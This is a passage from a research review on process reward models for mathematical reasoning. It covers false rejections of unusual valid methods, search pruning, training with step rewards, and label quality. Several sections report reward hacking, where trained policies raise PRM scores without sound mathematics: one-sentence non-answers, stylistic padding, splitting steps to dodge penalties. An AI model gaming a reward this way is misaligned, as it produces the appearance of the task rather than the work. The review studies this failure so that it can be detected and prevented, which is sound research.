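provided that the original steps keep their scores. Take the earlier ten-step solution, with nine steps at 0.98 and one wrongly rejected step at 0.2. Five restatements at 0.98 each raise its mean from about 0.90 to 0.93, so padding partly hides the rejected step, as it would also hide a real error. Under the minimum rule the score would stay at 0.2, and under the product rule it would fall from 0.17 to 0.15.

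This may be why the Qwen model looks much less stable here than in *Reward Under Attack*, where extra words changed its scores by only 0.01 on average. That experiment used the minimum and added words within steps. The measure of inflation is also relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. Low scores are probably common in this set because half of the original solutions contained a deliberate error.

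To explain the reordering results, Shihab and colleagues assume that reordering adds random noise to the scores, unrelated to the original score or to correctness. If the original scores have standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation τ, the correlation is multiplied by σ/√(σ² + τ²). They say Math-Shepherd's plot matches this prediction. But the plot contradicts their assumption that the noise is unrelated to correctness, since scores rise for wrong solutions and don't change for correct ones.

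Three annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, usually because a step came before something it needed. The rate was 3.6% for added steps and 1.1% for confident phrases. The researchers removed the invalid cases they found, but a rate of 11.3% implies about 530 invalid solutions among the 4,687 reorderings, and they removed only 313 solutions for any reason. Many invalid reorderings therefore probably remain, and a PRM should give those lower scores.

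In this experiment, a solution is correct if its final answer is right, so some of the "correct" solutions probably contain flawed steps, as many right-answer solutions in ProcessBench did. The model names are also worth checking against public releases before relying on the models' results. The paper lists a DeepSeek PRM that does not appear in the other experiments here, and a Skywork PRM with 8 billion parameters, whereas the other experiments use versions with 1.5 and 7 billion.

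### Replacing the method

None of these edits changes the solution's method. A calculus proof still uses calculus after GPT-4o rephrases it or someone swaps two of its steps. A PRM could therefore pass every test above and still score a correct solution that completes the square lower than one that takes a derivative.

Benchmarks can't fill this gap, because harder problems allow a wider variety of methods. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) estimates that 0.7% of GSM8K problems allow several distinct approaches, compared with 32.9% of the MATH training problems and 48.6% of a set from OlympiadBench.

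No published experiment appears to compare a PRM's scores for common and rare methods on the same problems, though a few projects come close. Song and colleagues included alternative correct solutions in PRMBench to test whether PRMs stay consistent across different solution paths. Half of the 14 PRMs scored higher than the human annotators, who got 96.2. But these solutions contain no errors, so a PRM that marks everything correct would get a perfect score. The solutions also aren't labeled by method.

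*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) compares pairs of strategies for the same problem by how likely each is to lead to a correct solution, so a valid strategy can rank lower because it is harder to carry out.

The most suitable material for these tests is in *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which groups human solutions to 80 American competition problems into 217 strategies. One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One solution counts the towers separately for each colour the leftover cube could be and adds the three cases, 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. Another places the leftover cube on top, so that every tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, and there are 9!/(2! · 3! · 4!) = 1,260 of those.

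The dataset also includes solutions by four recent language models, which found 50 valid strategies missing from the human collection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used the dataset to measure how many methods the models could find. They didn't score the solutions with PRMs, but someone else could.

In an experiment on minimizing x + 1/x, a single model would write proofs by calculus, by the inequality of means and by completing the square, each with the same number of steps and about the same number of words. This would keep source and length from favouring one method. Mathematicians would then check every step without a reference solution. Each proof would also need a copy with one false step, to measure how often the reward model accepts errors.

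Difficulty is harder to match. Expanding (√x − 1/√x)² may be harder for the PRM than differentiating 1/x. Researchers could estimate the difficulty of a key step by repeatedly prompting the language model that the PRM was trained from to verify that step in isolation, and recording how often it succeeds. They could then compare methods whose key steps are about equally hard to verify.

They would also need to count how often each method appears in the PRM's training data. This is possible for PRMs trained on PRM800K, which is public, but automatic measures of text similarity are poorly suited to it. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* finds that they become much less reliable when they have to track differences of approach. A human or a language model would have to classify the solutions, perhaps using the criteria in *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), which treat the order of calculation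 and the choice between substitution and elimination as superficial differences.

Even good criteria leave room for judgment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues group the three-case solution to the cube problem with one that starts from all 3⁸ colourings and subtracts the impossible ones, though many mathematicians would call these different methods.

With these measurements, one could fit the model

score = a + b · log(frequency) + c · difficulty + error,

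where a is a separate constant for each problem, frequency is the method's share of the training solutions to similar problems, and difficulty is the failure rate on the key step. A clearly positive b would mean that the PRM gives lower scores to rarer methods of equal difficulty. Methods that never appear in the training data would need a small positive frequency, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

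A positive b would not prove that the PRM's training data caused the penalty, because methods that are rare in PRM800K are probably also rare in the mathematics used to pretrain the underlying language model. To test the cause, researchers could train two copies of the same PRM on equally large datasets, one with many more examples of completing the square, and compare their scores on new problems. If the extra examples raise the scores for valid uses of the method but not for the matching incorrect versions, then bias in the PRM's training data caused the penalty.

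The experiment need not be very large. Suppose a PRM rejects 15% of solutions that use a common method and 30% of those that use a rare one, and that whether it rejects one solution to a problem is independent of whether it rejects the other. With one solution of each kind for each of the 80 problems in *Beyond Accuracy*, the expected difference would be about 2.3 standard errors, just enough to detect. With the 328 OlympiadBench problems that allow several approaches, the experiment could detect a smaller gap, about 15% versus 22%.

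## What rejected steps cost in search and in training

If a PRM gives rare methods lower scores, the harm depends on how the developer uses the scores. A false rejection usually matters least when the PRM is used to choose among finished solutions, since there is often a conventional one with the same answer.

Search gives the PRM more chances to discard a valid solution, because it prunes partial solutions after every step. Suppose only one partial solution is valid and it survives each round of pruning with probability 0.9. If the rounds are independent, it survives eight of them with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the PRM instead chose only among finished solutions, with the same 90% chance of picking the valid one, it would lose that solution only 10% of the time.

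Assuming that rejections are independent across rounds is pessimistic, because if the PRM's low scores all fell on the same tenth of valid paths, the other nine tenths would survive every round. Extra valid paths also raise the chance that at least one survives all eight rounds, to 68% with two independent paths and 89% with four. A rare method is vulnerable because few candidates use it, but pruning it lowers accuracy only if no conventional path in the search reaches the answer.

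In reinforcement learning, a false rejection makes the policy less likely to write similar steps on later problems, so the effect can persist after the developer stops using the PRM. False acceptances also do more damage here, because the policy learns to produce steps that the PRM overrates.

### Guided search against independent attempts

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes complete solutions independently. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on problems from GSM8K and MATH. From these models they trained PRMs on Math-Shepherd's step labels, and outcome value models to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right.

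Their beam search keeps b partial solutions. At each step, the policy generates eight continuations of each one, the verifier scores all 8b, and the search keeps the b highest-scoring continuations. The researchers compared the b complete solutions from this search with b independent attempts. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is correct, and averaged it over three runs.

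The table shows search coverage minus repeated-sampling coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on 500 MATH problems. In the held-out rows, neither the policy nor the verifier was trained on Level 5 problems, the hardest in the dataset.

| MATH level | PRM, 1 sample | PRM, 32 samples | Value model, 1 sample | Value model, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
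| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| 4, held out | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| 5, held out | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

With one sample, PRM-guided search did better at every level, partly because it generated about eight times as many steps. With 32 samples, it did worse at every level despite the extra computation. On the hardest problems, it went from 2.5 points ahead to 37.8 points behind. The reversal was smaller on grade-school problems, where it went from more than 20 points ahead to about 5 behind.

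To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined searches in which a value model kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if it earned a positive hard Monte Carlo label, based on 16 continuations for MATH and 4 for GSM8K. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and dataset, the value model discarded every valid path at some step. In the rest, the policy failed to produce a valid path. They did not repeat this analysis for PRMs, though they expect a similar result.

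Some of the discarded "valid" paths may have deserved a low score, because a path with a mistake is still labelled valid if the policy can repair it. The count also omits the unusual methods that are hardest for the policy to complete.

### Other reasons for the shortfall

Yu and colleagues conclude that verifier failures cause the shortfall and that unfamiliar problems make it worse. The evidence on unfamiliar problems is clear for value models, whose shortfall grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points when Level 4 was new to them and from 23.9 to 32.8 points when Level 5 was. For PRMs, the shortfall grew only from 43.8 to 46.1 points on Level 4 and from 37.8 to 39.1 points on Level 5. These increases amount to about three of the 128 Level 4 test problems and two of the 134 Level 5 problems. Holding out a level also changes the policy, and it tests the effect of unfamiliar difficulty levels rather than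 unfamiliar methods.

Search also has a coverage disadvantage that has little to do with wrong scores, because the paths in a beam often share their early steps and fail together. Suppose an independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time, a helpful PRM raises this to 20% for a path found by search, and 32 search paths overlap so much that they count as only four independent ones. With one sample, search succeeds 20% of the time and independent sampling 10%. With 32 samples, search has a 59% chance of finding at least one correct solution, compared with 97% for independent sampling, even though the PRM doubled the success rate of each path.

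This overlap can't explain everything. Yu and colleagues also tested the first round of pruning by itself, generating up to 256 opening steps per problem and checking whether the verifier kept at least one valid opening. With more openings, more problems had a valid one to keep, but the share of problems for which the verifier kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

They also tried replacing strict ranking with a random draw weighted by the value model's scores. In the most random version, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. Yet this version kept a valid path more often than strict ranking, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on each held-out level. A developer worried about losing unusual methods could keep a few low-scoring candidates at random, with little downside.

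None of this shows that valid paths got low scores, because paths are ranked against each other. A valid path scored at 0.8 still drops out if eight wrong ones score 0.9. With more candidates, it is more likely that some wrong path will score high, which would explain why extra candidates sometimes hurt. Random selection helps whether valid paths score too low or wrong ones score too high, and it also keeps a more varied set of paths.

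Pruning does less harm with a stronger PRM, at least when the developer needs only one answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with a policy from the same family on 23 sets of problems. Using the PRM to choose the best of eight finished solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search with four paths reached at most 71.9%, which was not significantly worse, but generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight finished solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, so choosing with the PRM missed an available correct answer on about 7% of problems even without pruning.

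Cinquin and colleagues also found that the PRM's scores were less informative early in a solution. The correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The researchers attribute this to the PRM's training, but even a PRM that judged every step correctly would show some difference, because a mistake can still follow a sound opening. Either way, search discards paths early, when the PRM's scores are least informative.

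### Avoiding low scores and exploiting high ones

A policy trained on step scores can learn to avoid valid steps that score low (false rejections) or to exploit the scoring by producing worthless steps that score high (false acceptances). Both raise the reward without improving the mathematics, so researchers can't tell from the reward alone which is happening.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports what looks like avoidance. The paper describes training URSA-8B, a model that solves mathematics problems with images, using GRPO. This algorithm has the policy write a group of solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. One version of the training added the average PRM score to the reward for a right answer, and another rewarded each step with its own score. Both had lower test accuracy than GRPO with rewards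 for right answers only. Responses also became shorter, with fewer steps, and the paper describes the policy's reasoning as more passive.

They trace this to the mostly negative labels on steps after a first mistake, which train the PRM to give late steps lower scores. If it gives the first four steps of a valid solution 0.95 each and the next four 0.75, the full solution averages 0.85, while a solution that stopped after four steps would average 0.95. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a PRM on different labels. A policy might also write shorter solutions just because each additional step is another chance of a low score.

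Their remedy is to use the scores only to detect sharp drops between consecutive steps, instead of as rewards. A right answer gets a reward of 1, or 1 − γ if the PRM's score falls by more than a set proportion at any point, and a wrong answer gets 0. The resulting model averaged 58.2% on six benchmarks, up from 54.7% before reinforcement learning.

An unusual but valid step could still trigger the penalty, and even a small penalty can have a large effect. Standard GRPO adjusts a solution's probability according to (r − m)/s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are right, but the PRM penalizes one, lowering its reward from 1 to 1 − γ. Then m = 1 − γ/8 and s = γ√7/8, so that solution's value is −√7, or about −2.6, however small γ is. A wrong solution among seven right ones gets the same value. On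 problems that the policy nearly always solves, a single false rejection can therefore count as heavily as a wrong answer. Leaving out the division by s would prevent this.

Tiwari and colleagues found that PRMs reacted little to style in rewording tests, but failed much worse when their scores were the only reward in training. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve it step by step.

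The Skywork run is a case of exploitation. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, while the original policy's scored 0.246. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it is unlikely to reflect much sound reasoning, because the policy's accuracy on the training problems was near zero.

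The Qwen run is closer to avoidance. This PRM looks for errors, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward, so the PRM has nothing to reject in a solution that makes no mathematical claims. But a policy this weak writes mostly wrong steps on AIME problems, so most of the steps it learned to avoid were probably wrong. The run shows that avoidance can be extreme, but it doesn't show a policy losing valid methods.

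Rewarding right answers as well as PRM scores can prevent such a collapse. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues used the same small Skywork PRM but gave right answers slightly more weight than its scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 84.6% to 88.0% on 500 MATH problems. Its AIME solutions also shrank from about 11,800 tokens to 2,800, but this isn't good evidence of avoidance because the reward included a penalty for long solutions.

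Summing step scores can also lead to reward hacking. *Stop Summation* attributes the problem mainly to the usual practice of crediting each step with the sum of later rewards, which encourages a policy to add high-scoring steps. Using the minimum of the later rewards instead produced results close to those from rewarding correct answers. However, one false rejection can then determine the credit for every step before it. *PRPO* (2026) argues that taking the minimum also discards the information in the higher scores. It attributes the early collapse of training on step scores alone to fluctuations in those scores.

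### Whether process rewards reduce diversity

A PRM that penalizes unusual steps should leave the policy with fewer ways to solve a problem. Studies testing this need to compare it with training that rewards only final answers, which also narrows a policy. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that, given many attempts per problem (512, for example), models trained with reinforcement learning solve fewer problems than the models they started from. During training, they also settle on fewer candidate answers, even for problems they never solve.

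*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in training. One adds the PRM's average step score to the reward for a right answer. The paper's own method, VPPO, uses the PRM only on solutions with wrong answers, to find the first mistake and reward most of what comes before it. The table shows the share of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 that each policy solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts.

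| Policy | Attempts | Before training | Right answers only | Right answers plus average score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1 | 6.5% | 15.4% | 12.4% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 128 | 47.0% | 49.9% | 46.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 4.4% | 19.1% | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 128 | 48.6% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 18.6% | 28.1% | 20.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 128 | 64.1% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 70.6% |

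Adding the average score lowered single-attempt accuracy for all three policies. With more attempts, the loss stayed about the same for one policy and shrank or disappeared for the other two. The loss should have grown if the score's main effect were to eliminate rare solutions, since extra attempts are how a policy finds them. VPPO beat training on right answers alone in every row. There are only 60 problems, so a three-point gap is about two problems.

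VPPO may do well partly because rewarding only right answers makes every step in a wrong solution less likely, including the valid steps before the first mistake. Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of the wrong solutions they sampled. In the running example, a policy might complete the square correctly and then write that the minimum is 0. Training on answers alone would discourage both steps, while a PRM that accepted the first could protect it. VPPO also never penalizes an unusual step in a solution with a right answer, because it doesn't apply the PRM to those solutions.

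Rewarding everything before the first error can still be exploited. When Liu and colleagues did this, the policy split its reasoning into many more steps, which left less text in the step the PRM rejected. They reduced the splitting by withholding the reward from the last part of the text before the error.

Two other studies report that step rewards preserve variety. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trains agents for data analysis and tracks the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps with outcome rewards alone but stayed near 0.18 when the researchers added process rewards. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose only with process rewards. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*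 (2025) also reports sustained exploration, but it derives step rewards from the policy itself, so the result is weak evidence of how a separately trained PRM would affect exploration.

These measures don't count the methods a policy uses. A policy could vary its wording and keep its entropy high while using calculus every time. It could also stop completing the square and still solve as many problems as before, if calculus worked on all of them. A direct test would sort solutions by method before and after training, as *Beyond Accuracy* does for competition problems.

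In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) penalized departures from the expected route more strictly than any PRM does. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems and rewarded a step only if its calculation matched one in the reference solution. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when the reward depended only on the final answer. On these problems, few of which allow several distinct approaches, the benefit of more detailed feedback evidently outweighed the harm of penalizing valid alternatives. But the reasoning became longer and often less coherent. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% under outcome rewards.

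### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not using a PRM in large-scale reinforcement learning. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the policy takes extra computation. The paper still considers PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search. Li and colleagues likewise cite reward hacking and cost to explain why commercial developers make limited use of PRMs in training.

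Neither account mentions valid steps that a PRM rejects because they are unfamiliar. The closest *DeepSeek-R1* comes is the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns limit exploration, which it gives as the reason for not first training R1-Zero on worked examples, not as an objection to PRMs. R1-Zero learned from rewards for right answers and correct formatting, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A strong policy can therefore learn without a PRM, but we don't know how adding one would have changed the result.

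Rewarding only the final answer gives an unusual method full credit whenever it reaches the right answer. This works when the task is to find the least value of x + 1/x for positive x, because a program can check that the answer is 2. It does not work when the task is to prove that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for positive x, because the conclusion is already given and only the steps can be wrong.

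## Whether better labels or stronger verifiers reduce false rejections

If the correct final answer isn't known, it can't be used to overrule a mistaken rejection, so the verifier itself has to improve. A developer can train it on better labels or use a more capable model to check the steps. The best evidence of whether false rejections come from biased data or limited capability is which change reduces them. A more lenient verifier also makes fewer false rejections, so each comparison needs two figures: the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions in which the verifier locates the first error. Unless stated otherwise, both figures below are for the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench.

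### One base model, eight sets of labels

The PRMs in this table all have about 7 billion parameters and all started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Correct solutions accepted | First errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues' data) | 128,000 | 60.1% | 12.6% |
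| Monte Carlo (Qwen team, smaller set) | 860,000 | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team, larger set) | 3–4 million | 28.0% | 13.2% |
| Monte Carlo (Skywork-PRM-7B) | not reported | 31.9% | 17.9% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Monte Carlo and judge in agreement (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 1.5 million | 85.5% | 55.7% |

Skywork-PRM-7B rejects 68.1% of the correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejects 14.5%. The Qwen model also locates three times as many errors, so it isn't merely lenient. Data bias could explain much of the gap, but the two PRMs differ in more than label quality and may have had very different amounts of data and different training objectives. Retuning Skywork's cut-off for OlympiadBench raised its acceptance rate from 31.9% to 48.1%, which closed 30% of the gap without changing the labels.

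Acceptance ranges from 28.0% to 93.8% across the first five rows, even though all five PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepts nearly everything, including most of the errors. Among the next three, more data went with more false rejections, while the share of errors located hardly changed. If extra data averaged out the noise, acceptance should have risen. A plausible reason is that a PRM trained on more data reproduces its labels more closely, and on hard problems those labels reflect the policy's failures after valid steps. But the datasets differ in other ways, so this is only a guess.

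Zhang and colleagues removed most of these confounds by applying Monte Carlo and judge labels to the same 860,000 solutions. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted more correct solutions and located more errors than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels. On grade-school problems, it accepted more correct solutions (99.0% against 91.2%) but located fewer errors (44.0% against 62.3%). Monte Carlo labels hurt performance where the policy was likely to fail, as one would expect from how they work.

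In a second experiment, the same team required more of the eight continuations to succeed before giving a step a positive hard label, and performance on ProcessBench fell as the requirement rose. If the policy succeeds half the time from a valid step, the chance of a wrong label is 0.4% when one success is enough and 64% when five are needed. The drop in performance also fits the idea that negative labels on valid steps do harm, although the team reports only overall scores.

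### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

To train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Zhang and colleagues started with about 500,000 problems with known answers. Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote six to eight solutions to each problem. The team gave each step a hard label based on eight continuations and dropped the steps after the first negative label. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, then checked each solution step by step. They kept a solution only if both methods agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. This consensus filtering cut 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. On a smaller set of 860,000 solutions, it kept about 40%, and a PRM trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's labels.

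Filtering reduces wrong labels on unusual steps largely by discarding those steps. If the policy succeeds from a valid step only 2% of the time, all eight continuations fail 85% of the time. If the judge also wrongly rejects 10% of valid steps, independently of the policy, and the two methods agree on the rest of the solution, then both accept the step 13% of the time and both reject it 9% of the time. The filter discards the solution in the remaining 78% of cases, and 39% of the surviving labels are wrong. For a step from which the policy succeeds half the time, the filter keeps 90% of the solutions, and almost every surviving label is right. A PRM trained on filtered data therefore sees few valid steps from which the policy rarely succeeds, and their labels are the least reliable. If the judge and the policy tend to fail on the same steps, as seems likely, an even larger share of the surviving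 labels is wrong.

The filtered PRM also rejects more correct solutions than the one trained on the judge's labels alone (14.5% against 2.9%), but it locates more than twice as many errors. It also had more training data, so not all of the difference comes from the filter. A developer who cared only about false rejections would prefer the judge's labels.

Human labels did well given how few there were. The PRM trained on PRM800K accepts slightly more correct OlympiadBench solutions than the filtered one, though all its training solutions came from one generator. Testing whether variety among writers matters would require varying the number of models that wrote the training solutions while keeping label quality fixed, and none of the comparisons here does that. The retrieval experiment came closest, but it changed what the PRM could look up rather than what it learned.

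### A higher F1 with almost as many false rejections

Xie and colleagues cleaned their labels in two stages. First, a judge filtered the continuations. Then they used the PRM's scores to override conflicting labels, in three rounds with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The next table gives results with the original labels, after the first stage and after both.

| Problems | Accepted, original | Accepted, stage one | Accepted, both | Located, original | Located, stage one | Located, both |
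|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.7% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 33.2% | 55.6% | 65.5% |
| MATH | 77.8% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 21.5% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 60.1% | 61.2% | 60.5% | 12.6% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 54.6% | 55.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 32.9% |

Across all four levels, the number of errors located rose from about 380 to 950 out of 2,221. The number of correct solutions rejected fell only from about 350 to 320 out of 1,179. Average F1 rose from 30.4 to 57.4.

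The PRM's acceptance of valid steps rose by about a point with the first stage, even though that stage only removes positive labels and so could have made the PRM reject more valid steps. Apparently a developer can remove false acceptances from the labels without increasing false rejections.

The second stage was the one meant to rescue valid steps. With it, the PRM accepted about 15 more of the 241 correct solutions on Omni-MATH, but two or three fewer on OlympiadBench. In the Qwen team's experiment, false rejections fell sharply. The 72-billion-parameter judge used there added new information about which steps are valid, unlike the PRM's own scores. The two experiments used different solutions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

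### Larger models and general critics

Increasing a PRM's size tenfold showed no sign of reducing false rejections, which is some evidence that limited capability is not their main cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter version of their PRM with the same method. On OlympiadBench, it located 67.9% of first errors, up from 55.7%, but accepted 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%. On Omni-MATH, it located 64.8% of first errors, up from 55.2%, but accepted 78.8% of correct solutions, down from 83.0%. The drops in acceptance amount to 12 and 10 solutions and could be due to chance. The larger model may have learned the mistakes in its labels more thoroughly, or it may have flagged real gaps that the annotators did not mark.

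Critic models are general language models prompted to find the first error. They provide another test because their mistakes can't come from a PRM's training labels. The figures come from the same two Qwen papers.

| Critic model | OlympiadBench: accepted | OlympiadBench: located | Omni-MATH: accepted | Omni-MATH: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 97.3% | 19.5% | 96.3% | 19.0% |
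| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 94.1% | 31.0% | 90.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.6% | 38.7% | 90.9% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 45.8% | 65.6% | 45.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 54.6% | 61.4% | 68.0% | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 95.6% | 80.2% | 91.7% | 74.8% |

The verifiers in the first five rows seem to differ mainly in strictness, since those that locate more errors also accept fewer correct solutions. Only o1-mini does well on both, which shows that a verifier can accept correct solutions without missing errors.

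QwQ-32B-Preview also reasons at length before answering, yet it rejects 45% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, so long reasoning is not enough to keep false rejections low. The comparison with GPT-4o is slightly uneven, because Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight answers from each open model but a single answer from GPT-4o and o1-mini. Voting should reduce false rejections, because "no error" can win with fewer than half the votes if a critic's false alarms fall on different steps each time. GPT-4o might have rejected fewer correct solutions with eight votes. QwQ's high rejection rate despite voting suggests that it flagged the same steps repeatedly.

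The PRM trained on labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct seems to have inherited some of that judge's leniency. Both models accept over 90% of correct solutions and miss most errors. However, the filtered PRM locates more errors than the judge (55.7% against 38.7%), so a labeller's ability evidently does not strictly limit that of a model trained on its labels.

### When the checker can't solve the problem

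The best direct evidence for a capability limit comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The study prompted 15 language models to judge whole solutions, including solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Verifiers were less likely to accept correct solutions as problems got harder, but their rate of catching wrong solutions showed no clear trend.

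This seems to happen because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. Their own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, and they then reject correct solutions that differ from it. In the second-hardest quarter of problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake. In the running example, a verifier that gets the derivative of 1/x wrong could find no minimum and reject every valid proof, including conventional ones.

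That leaves about 61% of the false rejections in that group without a detected solving mistake. The 39.1% figure may be too high or too low as a measure of capability, because another language model detected the mistakes and a mistake can appear in a verification without causing the verdict. More importantly, this study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. ProcessBench's annotators found a faulty step in 32% of such solutions at OlympiadBench level, so a verifier may be right to reject some of them.

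A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where the average of the two accuracies rose steadily with the verifier's own success at solving problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average levelled off at about 65%. Chance is 50%, so larger verifiers brought only a modest gain there. Which model wrote the solution mattered less when the solution was correct. On problems that every model could sometimes solve, most verifiers accepted over 70% of correct solutions from most models, and somewhat more from stronger models, including those from other model families. These results suggest that verifiers, at least prompted ones, have no general bias against solutions from unfamiliar models.

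Checking a step can nevertheless be easier than producing one. Pandit and colleagues had each of their three frontier models verify its own solutions to competition problems, and found that a model usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The comparison needs care, because a model that accepts everything judges exactly as many steps correctly as it wrote correctly. If it catches a share C of all steps as true errors and wrongly rejects a share F, then

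verification rate = solve rate − F + C.

A higher verification rate therefore means that the true errors caught outnumber the false rejections. It doesn't mean that false rejections are rare.

### Reasoning and running code before judging

An ordinary PRM has to produce its score in one pass, so it can't work through an unfamiliar step the way a generative verifier can. The verifier in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes an analysis of the step, writes a short program to check it, and reads the program's output before giving its verdict.

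For the completed square, the program could expand (√x − 1/√x)² symbolically, or compare x + 1/x with (√x − 1/√x)² + 2 at several values of x. The false version with + 1 would fail both checks. Neither check depends on having seen the method before. A program is less useful for a step such as "it is enough to consider the case where a is largest", which requires checking that the argument covers every case.

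A verifier can also use extra computation to repeat the check. Zhao and colleagues sample several verifications of each step, average the scores and accept the step if the average is at least one half. This can correct occasional errors, but not errors the verifier makes most of the time. If each verification independently rejects a valid step 30% of the time, a majority of nine rejects it 10% of the time, but if each rejects it 70% of the time, the majority rejects it 90% of the time. Repetition could therefore help distinguish the two kinds of error, because a false rejection that persists across many votes probably reflects a missing ability or a learned bias in the verifier.

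GenPRM needed only about 23,000 training examples. With repeated checks, its 7-billion-parameter version beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's average F1 of 78.3, which is good evidence that more computation during checking can substitute for a larger model. However, F1 scores don't show whether the gain came from accepting more correct solutions.

The training labels are another reason for caution. Zhao and colleagues hold that a good step should be both correct and useful, so they divide the policy's success rate after the step by its rate before it and label the step negative if the ratio is below 0.8. If rewriting x + 1/x as (x² + 1)/x lowers the policy's success rate from 50% to 30%, the ratio is 0.6 and this valid step gets a negative label. A valid step can also get a negative label by chance. On the hardest problems the team samples 128 continuations per step, far more than usual,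 but if the true success rate is 2% both before and after the step, each estimate rests on two or three successes and the ratio falls below 0.8 about 40% of the time. A second model, QwQ-32B, then judges every step, and the team discards any solution on which the two sets of labels differ. This removed about half the data, presumably including many valid detours.

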